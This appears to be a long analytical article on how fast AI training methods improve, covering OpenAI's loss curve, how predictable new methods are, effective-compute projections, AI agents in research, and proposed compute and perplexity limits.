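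A similar debate concerns Anthropic. 虎嗅网 reports METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have been growing 1.9 times as fast as the historical trend, and many people attribute this to help from coding agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted later than OpenAI.

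Both arguments show that a change in one company's timing can easily look like a faster rate of discovery. AI agents may still have contributed. Measuring their contribution would require knowing which improvements they found or tested, and how long researchers would have taken without the agents.

### Possible measurement artifacts

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artifact of the measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as doubtful but possible, and adds that OpenAI acknowledges its held-out dataset is small.

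All the models predict the same passages, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects every model, and the test's small size does not by itself explain a sudden fall. A bigger danger is that newer models may have trained on text that happens to resemble the test. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, or used newer code with the same libraries, the loss on its own codebase could fall faster than the loss on other text. Results on several unrelated texts would help show whether this happened.

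OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have affected the earlier part of the curve. If the new tokens covered 5% more characters on average, a model that predicted code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the curve would understate the progress between 2023 and 2025. The faster fall in 2026 would not be affected unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

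### Why benchmarks show no matching break

According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend in 2026, though one might expect benchmark scores to have accelerated if pretraining really improved much faster that year. This is the best reason to suspect that the apparent speedup is an artifact, but there is another explanation.

The capability measures had accelerated earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four of them and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit used separate trends for non-reasoning models and reasoning models, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat during much of that period. The three measures that accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a program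 can easily check answers for reinforcement learning. The fourth showed no acceleration; it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed that models differ both in the quality of their base models and in how effectively they use long answers. Benchmark scores reflect both, because the tests let models write as much as they need, but log-perplexity measures only the base model. The contribution of each to progress could have changed over time. For example, suppose better use of long answers once added 12 points a year to OpenAI's capability score and better pretraining added 4. If those contributions changed to 6 and 10, the score would still rise by 16 points a year, but log-perplexity would fall much faster than before.

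This hypothesis comes from a preliminary research note, but Anthropic's experience is consistent with part of it. According to Techkoll, Kaplan observed that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved the scores of Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss, much as happened between GPT-4o and o3. It remains unclear why progress in using long answers would have slowed while pretraining improved.

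### From loss to compute-equivalent gain

Even if OpenAI's losses are accurate, they don't give a compute-equivalent gain. On the usual scaling curve, if the loss falls from L₁ to L₂, effective compute has grown by a factor of

((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/α)

The losses therefore determine only the growth in effective compute, and only if one knows the floor E and the exponent α for this particular text. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76. The implied increase in effective compute varies enormously with the two assumptions:

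| Assumed floor E | α = 0.093 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7-fold | 37-fold |
| 0.3 | 21-fold | 280-fold |
| 0.5 | 130-fold | 9,000-fold |

Some of these combinations would not fit OpenAI's actual scaling curve. A few models of different sizes, trained with the same recipe, would show the slope of that curve and greatly narrow the range. Judging by Magic's results on private code, lowering the loss by the same proportion, about 16%, would take its recipe around 70 times more compute starting from its smallest run, and more than 100 times starting from the next one. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's models are much larger and its code may be easier or harder to predict.

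Even if we knew how much OpenAI's effective compute grew, we would not know how much of that growth came from greater efficiency rather than more training compute. A 130-fold rise in effective compute would mean a 4.3-fold gain in efficiency if training compute rose 30-fold, but only a 1.3-fold gain if it rose 100-fold. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOPs, which would make it possible to separate the two.

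It would also help to know each run's parameter and token counts, and the compute used to produce synthetic training text. To separate the effect of better data from that of better methods, OpenAI would have to train an old recipe on its new text and a new recipe on its old text, as Patel and Han did with public recipes and text.

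## How predictable is the next better method?

Researchers have rarely foreseen which training method would win next or how much it would save. The total gain is easier to forecast than any single discovery, but still only roughly. Plausible rates run from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year, or from 4-fold to 1,000-fold over three years. Adam and the transformer were unexpected winners that more or less stayed best for years, but few other methods have done so, contrary to what some people claim.

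### What would count as a surprise

The best evidence that better methods arrive unexpectedly would be forecasts that listed the methods most likely to succeed and left out the one that did, but hardly anyone made such forecasts. Forecasters in 2021 underestimated future MMLU scores, but scores can rise because of more compute as well as better methods, so that error doesn't by itself show that the methods were a surprise.

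Researchers have also overlooked useful methods when they already had all the parts, but this is weaker evidence of surprise. Any large developer could have run Chinchilla's small test in 2020, and much of Muon's mathematics was six years old when Muon appeared. These examples rely on hindsight, because an idea that looks obvious now was once one of hundreds, and most of the others would have failed.

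When several groups find the same method independently at about the same time, that suggests it was predictable. DeepSeek's R1, released just four months after OpenAI announced o1, was only partly independent. DeepSeek used an algorithm it had published before o1, but OpenAI had by then said publicly that large-scale reinforcement learning worked, so DeepSeek knew the approach was worth the compute.

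People outside a company also can't easily distinguish an unexpected discovery from a secret one. Before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, its own researchers presumably expected the model to do well. A forecaster who sees only finished models will be surprised more often than one who sees the experiments, even if research advances steadily.

### How long winners last

Researchers would have to keep testing a winning method against new rivals, with equal tuning, to show that it stayed best and not just popular. Adam has some evidence of this kind, because comparisons from 2021 and 2023 found no clear successor. But SOAP, which builds on the 2018 optimizer Shampoo, later beat a well-tuned AdamW. Adam may therefore have stopped being the best method years before most developers noticed, though the gap was probably small.

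The transformer has lasted partly because researchers kept changing it. Newer versions use different normalization, activation functions and position encodings, and many send each token through only some of their weights. They still combine attention and feed-forward layers, as the 2017 original did, but a developer who used the original design today would be at a disadvantage.

Adam and the transformer have lasted longer than the other successful methods, so they aren't typical. OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data was the standard advice for two years, and BERT's next-sentence prediction lost its main supporting evidence within a year.

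Better methods have replaced old ones too rarely for us to estimate the rate with any precision. Since 2014, developers of language models have replaced their main architecture once and begun to replace their main optimizer once. Counting 12 years for each component, that is roughly two replacements in 24 years, or one every 12 years. If replacements occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval runs from one every 3 years to one every 100, so a method that stays dominant for ten years could be normal or very unusual.

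### Too many combinations

Researchers miss good methods partly because they can't test every combination of changes. Twenty optional changes make 2²⁰, or about a million, possible recipes. If each test took as much compute as the three-minute NanoGPT record, testing them all would take about as much as training Gopher. The results also might not apply to larger models.

To save compute, researchers usually test one change at a time. Testing 20 changes this way takes only 21 runs, including the baseline, but it misses changes that work only together. For example, the new loss for ResNet-50 hardly worked with the old optimizer. Testing every pair would take another 190 runs, and some useful recipes combine more than two changes.

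This explanation fits methods with many interacting parts, but it fits Chinchilla less well. Chinchilla's main improvement came from changing a single ratio, which researchers had already studied but got wrong because of how they ran and measured their small experiments.

### Habits from an early success

After a method succeeds, other researchers copy its settings, write software for it and learn how to fix its problems. Any new method is then compared with one that has had years of tuning. Suppose a new optimizer is 1.3 times as fast as the old one when both have good settings, but poor settings halve its speed. In a quick first test with poor settings, it will look 35% slower than the well-tuned old one, and its inventor may give up.

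Copied settings can also make a new method look better than it is, as happened when researchers used GPT-3's learning rate for AdamW. An early success can therefore delay a good replacement and lead researchers to report one where there isn't one.

Developers change methods more readily when the alternative takes little work to try. Moonshot scaled Muon's updates so that developers could reuse settings already chosen for AdamW, which probably helped Muon spread. A new architecture usually requires more new software and more tuning, so it would need a larger advantage to attract the same interest.

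### Hardware that favours some methods

In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the basic methods by the 1980s, but training large image networks became practical only with graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games.

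Current chips are very fast at multiplying large matrices. This favours the transformer over the LSTM and also favours Muon, which relies on matrix multiplication. An alternative that needed half the FLOPs but used the chip a quarter as efficiently would take twice as long to train.

The hardware lottery helps predict the next better method by ruling out methods that run badly on existing chips. But many unsuccessful methods also consist of matrix multiplication, which these chips do well, so the hardware lottery doesn't identify which method will succeed. Researchers can also find uses for parts of the computer that others ignore, as Brunborg did by using CPUs to look up n-gram hints.

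A change in hardware could make an old idea useful again. A forecaster would then have to predict future chip designs as well as research, although chip companies announce some of their plans years ahead.

### Simple methods that need scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered a different explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods work better once there is enough compute. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

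Some later evidence fits this view. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and DeepSeek-R1 learned from simple checks of final answers after its developers had tried more elaborate schemes with disappointing results. Researchers with small budgets would tend to underrate such methods, because their advantage appears only in large runs.

However, the bitter lesson's advice to prefer general methods leaves many candidates, so it is easier to apply once the best method is known. Sutton recommended search as well as learning, but tree search was one of the schemes DeepSeek abandoned. Evolution strategies are also simple and can use almost unlimited compute, but training ordinary transformers still takes far less compute with backpropagation.

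Forethought adds that greater scale can make a good method hard to miss. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM, perhaps by 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. In a small experiment in 2017, poor tuning could have hidden much more of the advantage. On this view, the growth of compute makes some discoveries likely, even if nobody can name them in advance.

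### Most proposed improvements fail

A history of successful methods makes research look more surprising than it is, because it leaves out the failures. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* raises this problem for the speedrun. Muon came with the third record and another deep idea, Paired Head Attention, came with the 58th. The public history doesn't show how many equally ambitious ideas failed in between.

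*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google, tested dozens of published changes to the transformer in the same software. Most made no meaningful difference. The changes that did help were mostly minor or had been developed in that software, which suggests that some of the original gains depended on details of the code.

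Narang's team generally did not retune the settings for each change, so some good ideas may have failed only because the settings didn't suit them. The team thought this was a reasonable test because a method that needs a lot of retuning is less useful in practice. Many later language models adopted SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which were among the successful changes, so the experiment was fairly good at identifying small improvements that would last.

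In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Jean Kaddour and colleagues tested three kinds of methods meant to save training compute: changing the number of active layers during training, choosing which examples to learn from, and using new optimizers. They trained BERT and a similar model, T5, for fixed amounts of time. The gains disappeared when ordinary training used a learning-rate schedule that finished within the same time.

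If good ideas are rare, we should expect such failures even when researchers are careful and honest. Suppose one idea in ten would help a large model, and 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones pass a small experiment. Out of 100 ideas, 8 good and 18 bad ones pass, so about 70% of those that pass won't help a large model.

A sceptic can be right about most new methods and still miss the important ones. Wen and colleagues listed ten optimizers that were supposed to beat AdamW, and only one of them, Muon, has spread widely. Someone who predicted that all ten would fail would have been right nine times, but missing Muon would matter more to a forecast of total progress than the nine correct predictions.

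### Steady totals from unpredictable discoveries

The opposing view is that overall efficiency improves steadily, even though individual discoveries may surprise people. Computer chips improved steadily for decades, although engineers could not have listed the necessary inventions at the start. Hernandez and Brown found a fairly regular trend in image recognition, and Magic attributes its large gain to tens of changes.

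The argument depends on how large the individual discoveries are. Suppose the average gain is threefold a year and comes from about 30 equal, independent discoveries. The number of discoveries will vary by chance, but a typical year will bring a gain between 2.5-fold and 3.7-fold. Forecasters could therefore predict the total quite well without knowing anything about the next discovery.

If the same long-run average came entirely from tenfold jumps, they would arrive about once every two years. Any given year would have a 62% chance of no jump, a 30% chance of one and an 8% chance of two or more. The average over several decades could still be forecast, though with a much larger random error than before, but a forecast for next year would be nearly useless.

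Actual progress seems to combine both patterns. Most speedrun records save very little time, but Brunborg's was a sixfold jump. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in pretraining up to 2023 to only two changes, whose benefits grew with compute, so a trend can be steady even if discoveries are irregular.

Progress can also be uneven at one company while the field as a whole advances steadily. For example, a company may apply two years of research to a model all at once, as gw thinks OpenAI did. The best available model will then improve fastest in years when the leading company makes unusually large gains.

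The total gain is easier to predict than the next method, but forecasters have sometimes misjudged it too. Epoch AI cites Cotra's *bioanchors* model, which originally gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. The writer Scott Alexander argues that this date may have been more than a decade too late because the model's yearly rate of software progress was too low.

### Projecting effective compute over three years

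A simple projection shows how much the choice of rate matters. Let training compute grow g-fold a year and efficiency improve r-fold a year. After t years, effective compute has grown by a factor of

(g·r)^t·J

where J is the size of any rare jump, or 1 if there is none. The table assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year, or 64-fold over three years. The jump is tenfold, similar to Epoch AI's rough estimate for the first reasoning models.

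| Yearly efficiency gain | Efficiency after 3 years | Efficiency with one jump | Effective compute after 3 years | Effective compute with one jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.1 | 41 | 260 | 2,600 |
| 3-fold | 27 | 270 | 1,700 | 17,000 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 10,000 | 64,000 | 640,000 |

Over the three years, one jump would raise the average gain at the slow rate from 1.6-fold to 3.4-fold a year, more than the threefold rate without a jump. Someone looking back at those years might then infer a fast, steady trend and predict that it would continue.

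The three rates come from different kinds of evidence. The 1.6-fold rate describes the NanoGPT speedrun, in which the training text stays fixed. Ho and colleagues estimated the threefold rate for pretraining up to 2023, and the tenfold rate is Anson Ho's guess for all training, including better data and post-training. The periods behind the last two rates already include large jumps, so adding another jump to those rates may count the same kind of progress twice.

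Epoch AI lists an estimate higher than tenfold, a guess by Aaron Scher of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Over three years, the ends of that interval give gains of 8-fold and 8 million-fold, so a calculation with such inputs can't support a precise forecast.

Rare jumps also make a single best guess misleading. If the slow rate applies and there is a 40% chance of one tenfold jump within three years, the three-year gain will be 4.1-fold without the jump or 41-fold with it. The median is 4.1 and the mean is 19, but a 19-fold gain cannot happen under these assumptions. A forecast should give both outcomes and their probabilities.

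The record is little help in choosing that 40%. If each component is replaced once every 12 years on average, the chance that either the main architecture or the main optimizer is replaced within three years is about 39%. But across the interval for the replacement rate, that chance ranges from 6% to 84%. Not every replacement brings a large gain, either. Muon's was probably less than 1.5-fold.

Forecasts of dates differ less than forecasts of effective compute, provided that training compute keeps growing. Suppose a certain ability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute:

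| Yearly efficiency gain | Years if compute grows fourfold a year | With an immediate tenfold jump | Years if compute stays fixed | With an immediate tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3.7 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Forecasts based on the slow and fast rates differ by less than two years if compute keeps growing, but by almost 12 years if it stays fixed. The rate of efficiency gains therefore matters most for predicting what would happen if governments or companies stopped increasing training compute.

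In that case, the forecaster also has to decide whether the old rate would continue. Forethought suggests thinking of methods as belonging to pools, each of which becomes available at a certain level of compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers might exhaust the available pool, and progress would slow. But a pool that opens at a much higher level of compute could contain more or better methods than earlier ones, so a forecast based on past rates could also be too low.

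### AI agents as researchers

All these rates describe research done mostly by people, and AI agents could change that. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

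Its November figures give a more detailed picture, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help rose as follows:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the longer tasks grew faster in relative terms, but it ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't mean that agents did 46% of OpenAI's research. Successfully monitoring a run is also much less likely to lead to a new method than a good idea for an experiment is.

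OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity. People still choose research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A single slow step can also limit how much a whole project speeds up. If waiting for experiments takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the project becomes only 2.2 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast.

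Pachocki's suggestion about 2027 is also more cautious than some reports of it. In overfeed.news's summary, OpenAI "could conceivably" see a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as that year, where "similar" seems to refer to AI's recent results in mathematics. He gives an early possible date but no probability or expected gain, so the prediction can't be used directly in the formula above.

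A computer can often check a finished mathematical proof with little compute, but a researcher has to train models to find out whether a new training method works. Agents could produce thousands of plausible methods and still have to wait for enough compute to test them. They would help more if they could predict which tests were worth running.

### What a year of automated research might bring

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers a later stage, when AI systems can do all the research at an AI company. Its author's median guess is that software progress in the first year would multiply effective compute by a million, as much as six years of progress at tenfold a year. The author calls the essay more speculative than usual.

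The author also tries to translate this number into ability. Each tenfold increase could provide three times as many copies of the AI, with each copy running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. That improvement in rank would move a researcher from 1,000th best in the field to 50th. A developer could choose a different mix, such as fewer copies with greater ability.

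The author imagines starting with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. After six tenfold increases, there would be about 20 million, working at 200 times human speed. The author thinks ranking AI against human researchers understates how fast it would improve beyond the best human, so prefers to measure quality in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's abilities vary. Each tenfold increase would add about 1.2 standard deviations.

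The evidence for 1.2 is thin. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take, with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Some later comparisons on mathematics and programming contests gave similar results. Applying this to systems far above the best human requires extrapolating beyond all the human data. Better reasoning may also help less in fields where progress depends on slow experiments.

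Redwood estimates that effective compute rises 15-fold in an ordinary year, including growth in training compute. At that rate, the guessed six tenfold increases equal about five years of overall AI progress. If much of the earlier progress came from better methods that researchers found through larger runs, a year of research with nearly fixed compute could bring much less.

Epoch AI discusses this disagreement in terms of r, the return to research effort (unrelated to the yearly rate above). Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, which is 1.4 if r is 0.5 and 4 if r is 2. When r is above 1, better AI can produce more research, which produces still better AI, at an increasing rate, but when r is below 1, this feedback gradually weakens.

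Many estimates of r assumed that efficiency improves threefold a year. Assuming tenfold instead would roughly double r, because ln 10 is about 2.1 times ln 3. However, if larger training runs caused part of the improvement, the same estimates attribute too much of it to research effort. Anson Ho thinks this second correction makes runaway progress less likely than he had believed. He still gives about a 15% chance to something like five tenfold software gains in a year.

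### Too few large experiments

Both the rate of discovery and the effect of AI agents depend on how many useful experiments a developer can run. Suppose a developer has 10²⁷ FLOPs a year for research. It could run 10,000 tests of 10²³ FLOPs or 100 tests of 10²⁵. With the smaller tests it could try many more ideas, but it would be more likely to adopt methods that fail in large models and to reject methods that work only in large models.

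Developers do run into both problems. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI adds that reasoning training might have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers could have thought of it then, but they needed a stronger model to see the benefit.

A company that buys more chips can't necessarily run more large tests. If its final training runs become four times as large each year, and useful tests must grow with them, it needs four times as much research compute each year to run the same number of tests. AI agents can generate more ideas, but they don't reduce the compute that each test needs.

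Agents can help by choosing better experiments. If they raised the share of tested ideas that work from 10% to 20%, the same compute would produce twice as many useful results. They could also stop bad runs early or find bugs before a run starts. Monitoring, which had a 79% success rate, could therefore save compute even if the agents never proposed a new method.

More efficient training also eases the bottleneck, but only for some experiments. If a base model of a given ability takes a tenth as much compute to train, testing post-training on such a model takes a tenth as much compute too. A test that has to use a certain number of parameters or tokens, for example to see whether a large run is stable, may need nearly as much compute as before.

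Leading training runs may also be smaller than outsiders think. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and many took far less. If so, a company with a large research budget could run more tests near the size of its final models, and the bottleneck would be weaker than estimates based on larger runs suggest.

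### Limits on training compute

Better training also affects rules meant to limit AI's abilities. A fixed limit in FLOPs allows more capable models each year as methods improve. Forethought describes a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOPs. After three years, a run at that limit would match one that needed the following amount of compute with the original methods:

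| Yearly efficiency gain | Equivalent compute after 3 years | Limit needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |

The proposal cites a threefold yearly gain as a reason to restrict research as well as compute. Forethought replies that if many methods help mainly in large runs, progress below the limit would be slower than threefold a year. A limit on compute would then work better than its supporters expect, and they would have less reason to ban research, a step they themselves consider controversial.

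Existing models suggest that progress at a fixed level of compute can still be substantial. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The two models used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU. From this and related models, Epoch AI estimates a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The comparison includes better data and possibly lessons from larger models, but developers could still use those under a limit on FLOPs.

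McCandlish's statement also shows that a threshold can miss leading models. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases used fewer than that in a single training run, although their totals could be higher. If a regulator lowered the threshold, it would also cover more models from other developers, including some much less capable ones.

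### Limits on perplexity

Pachocki's proposal sets a limit on perplexity partly because perplexity measures the result of pretraining. If a better method lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, the limit still applies. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but doubts it is exactly the right measure.

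Better pretraining would still make the limit cheaper to reach. If training efficiency tripled every year, a $100 million run would cost about $3.7 million after three years, even if chips became no cheaper. Many more companies could then train a model at the limit, and an agreement among today's leading developers would need to cover those newcomers too.

Models with the same perplexity can also differ in what they can do. Ivanov found that open reasoning models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index at a given perplexity. Three more years at that rate would add about 21 points, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Lorica, describing Anthropic's response, notes that developers would have a stronger incentive to improve reinforcement learning if they could no longer improve pretraining.

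Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it can help predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Choosing the limit is also hard. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which values on OpenAI's curve.

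Developers could also change the measured value without making a model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any test that contains one, although it may be nearly as useful as before. An auditor would notice this trick, but might miss unusual training data or a new objective with a similar but smaller effect.

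Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while a limit is in force, researchers can keep finding better methods without using them in a large model. If efficiency tripled each year, the methods would be 27 times as efficient after three years. If the limit were then lifted or broken, developers could catch up quickly. Someone could also leak or steal the methods before that.

They still think the proposal would help, because a delay gives people more time to prepare even if progress is faster afterwards. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, though this would be harder to maintain if developers kept increasing compute. A plan called *AI 2040* would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOPs by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought argues that these larger runs would make methods that depend on scale increasingly easy to find.
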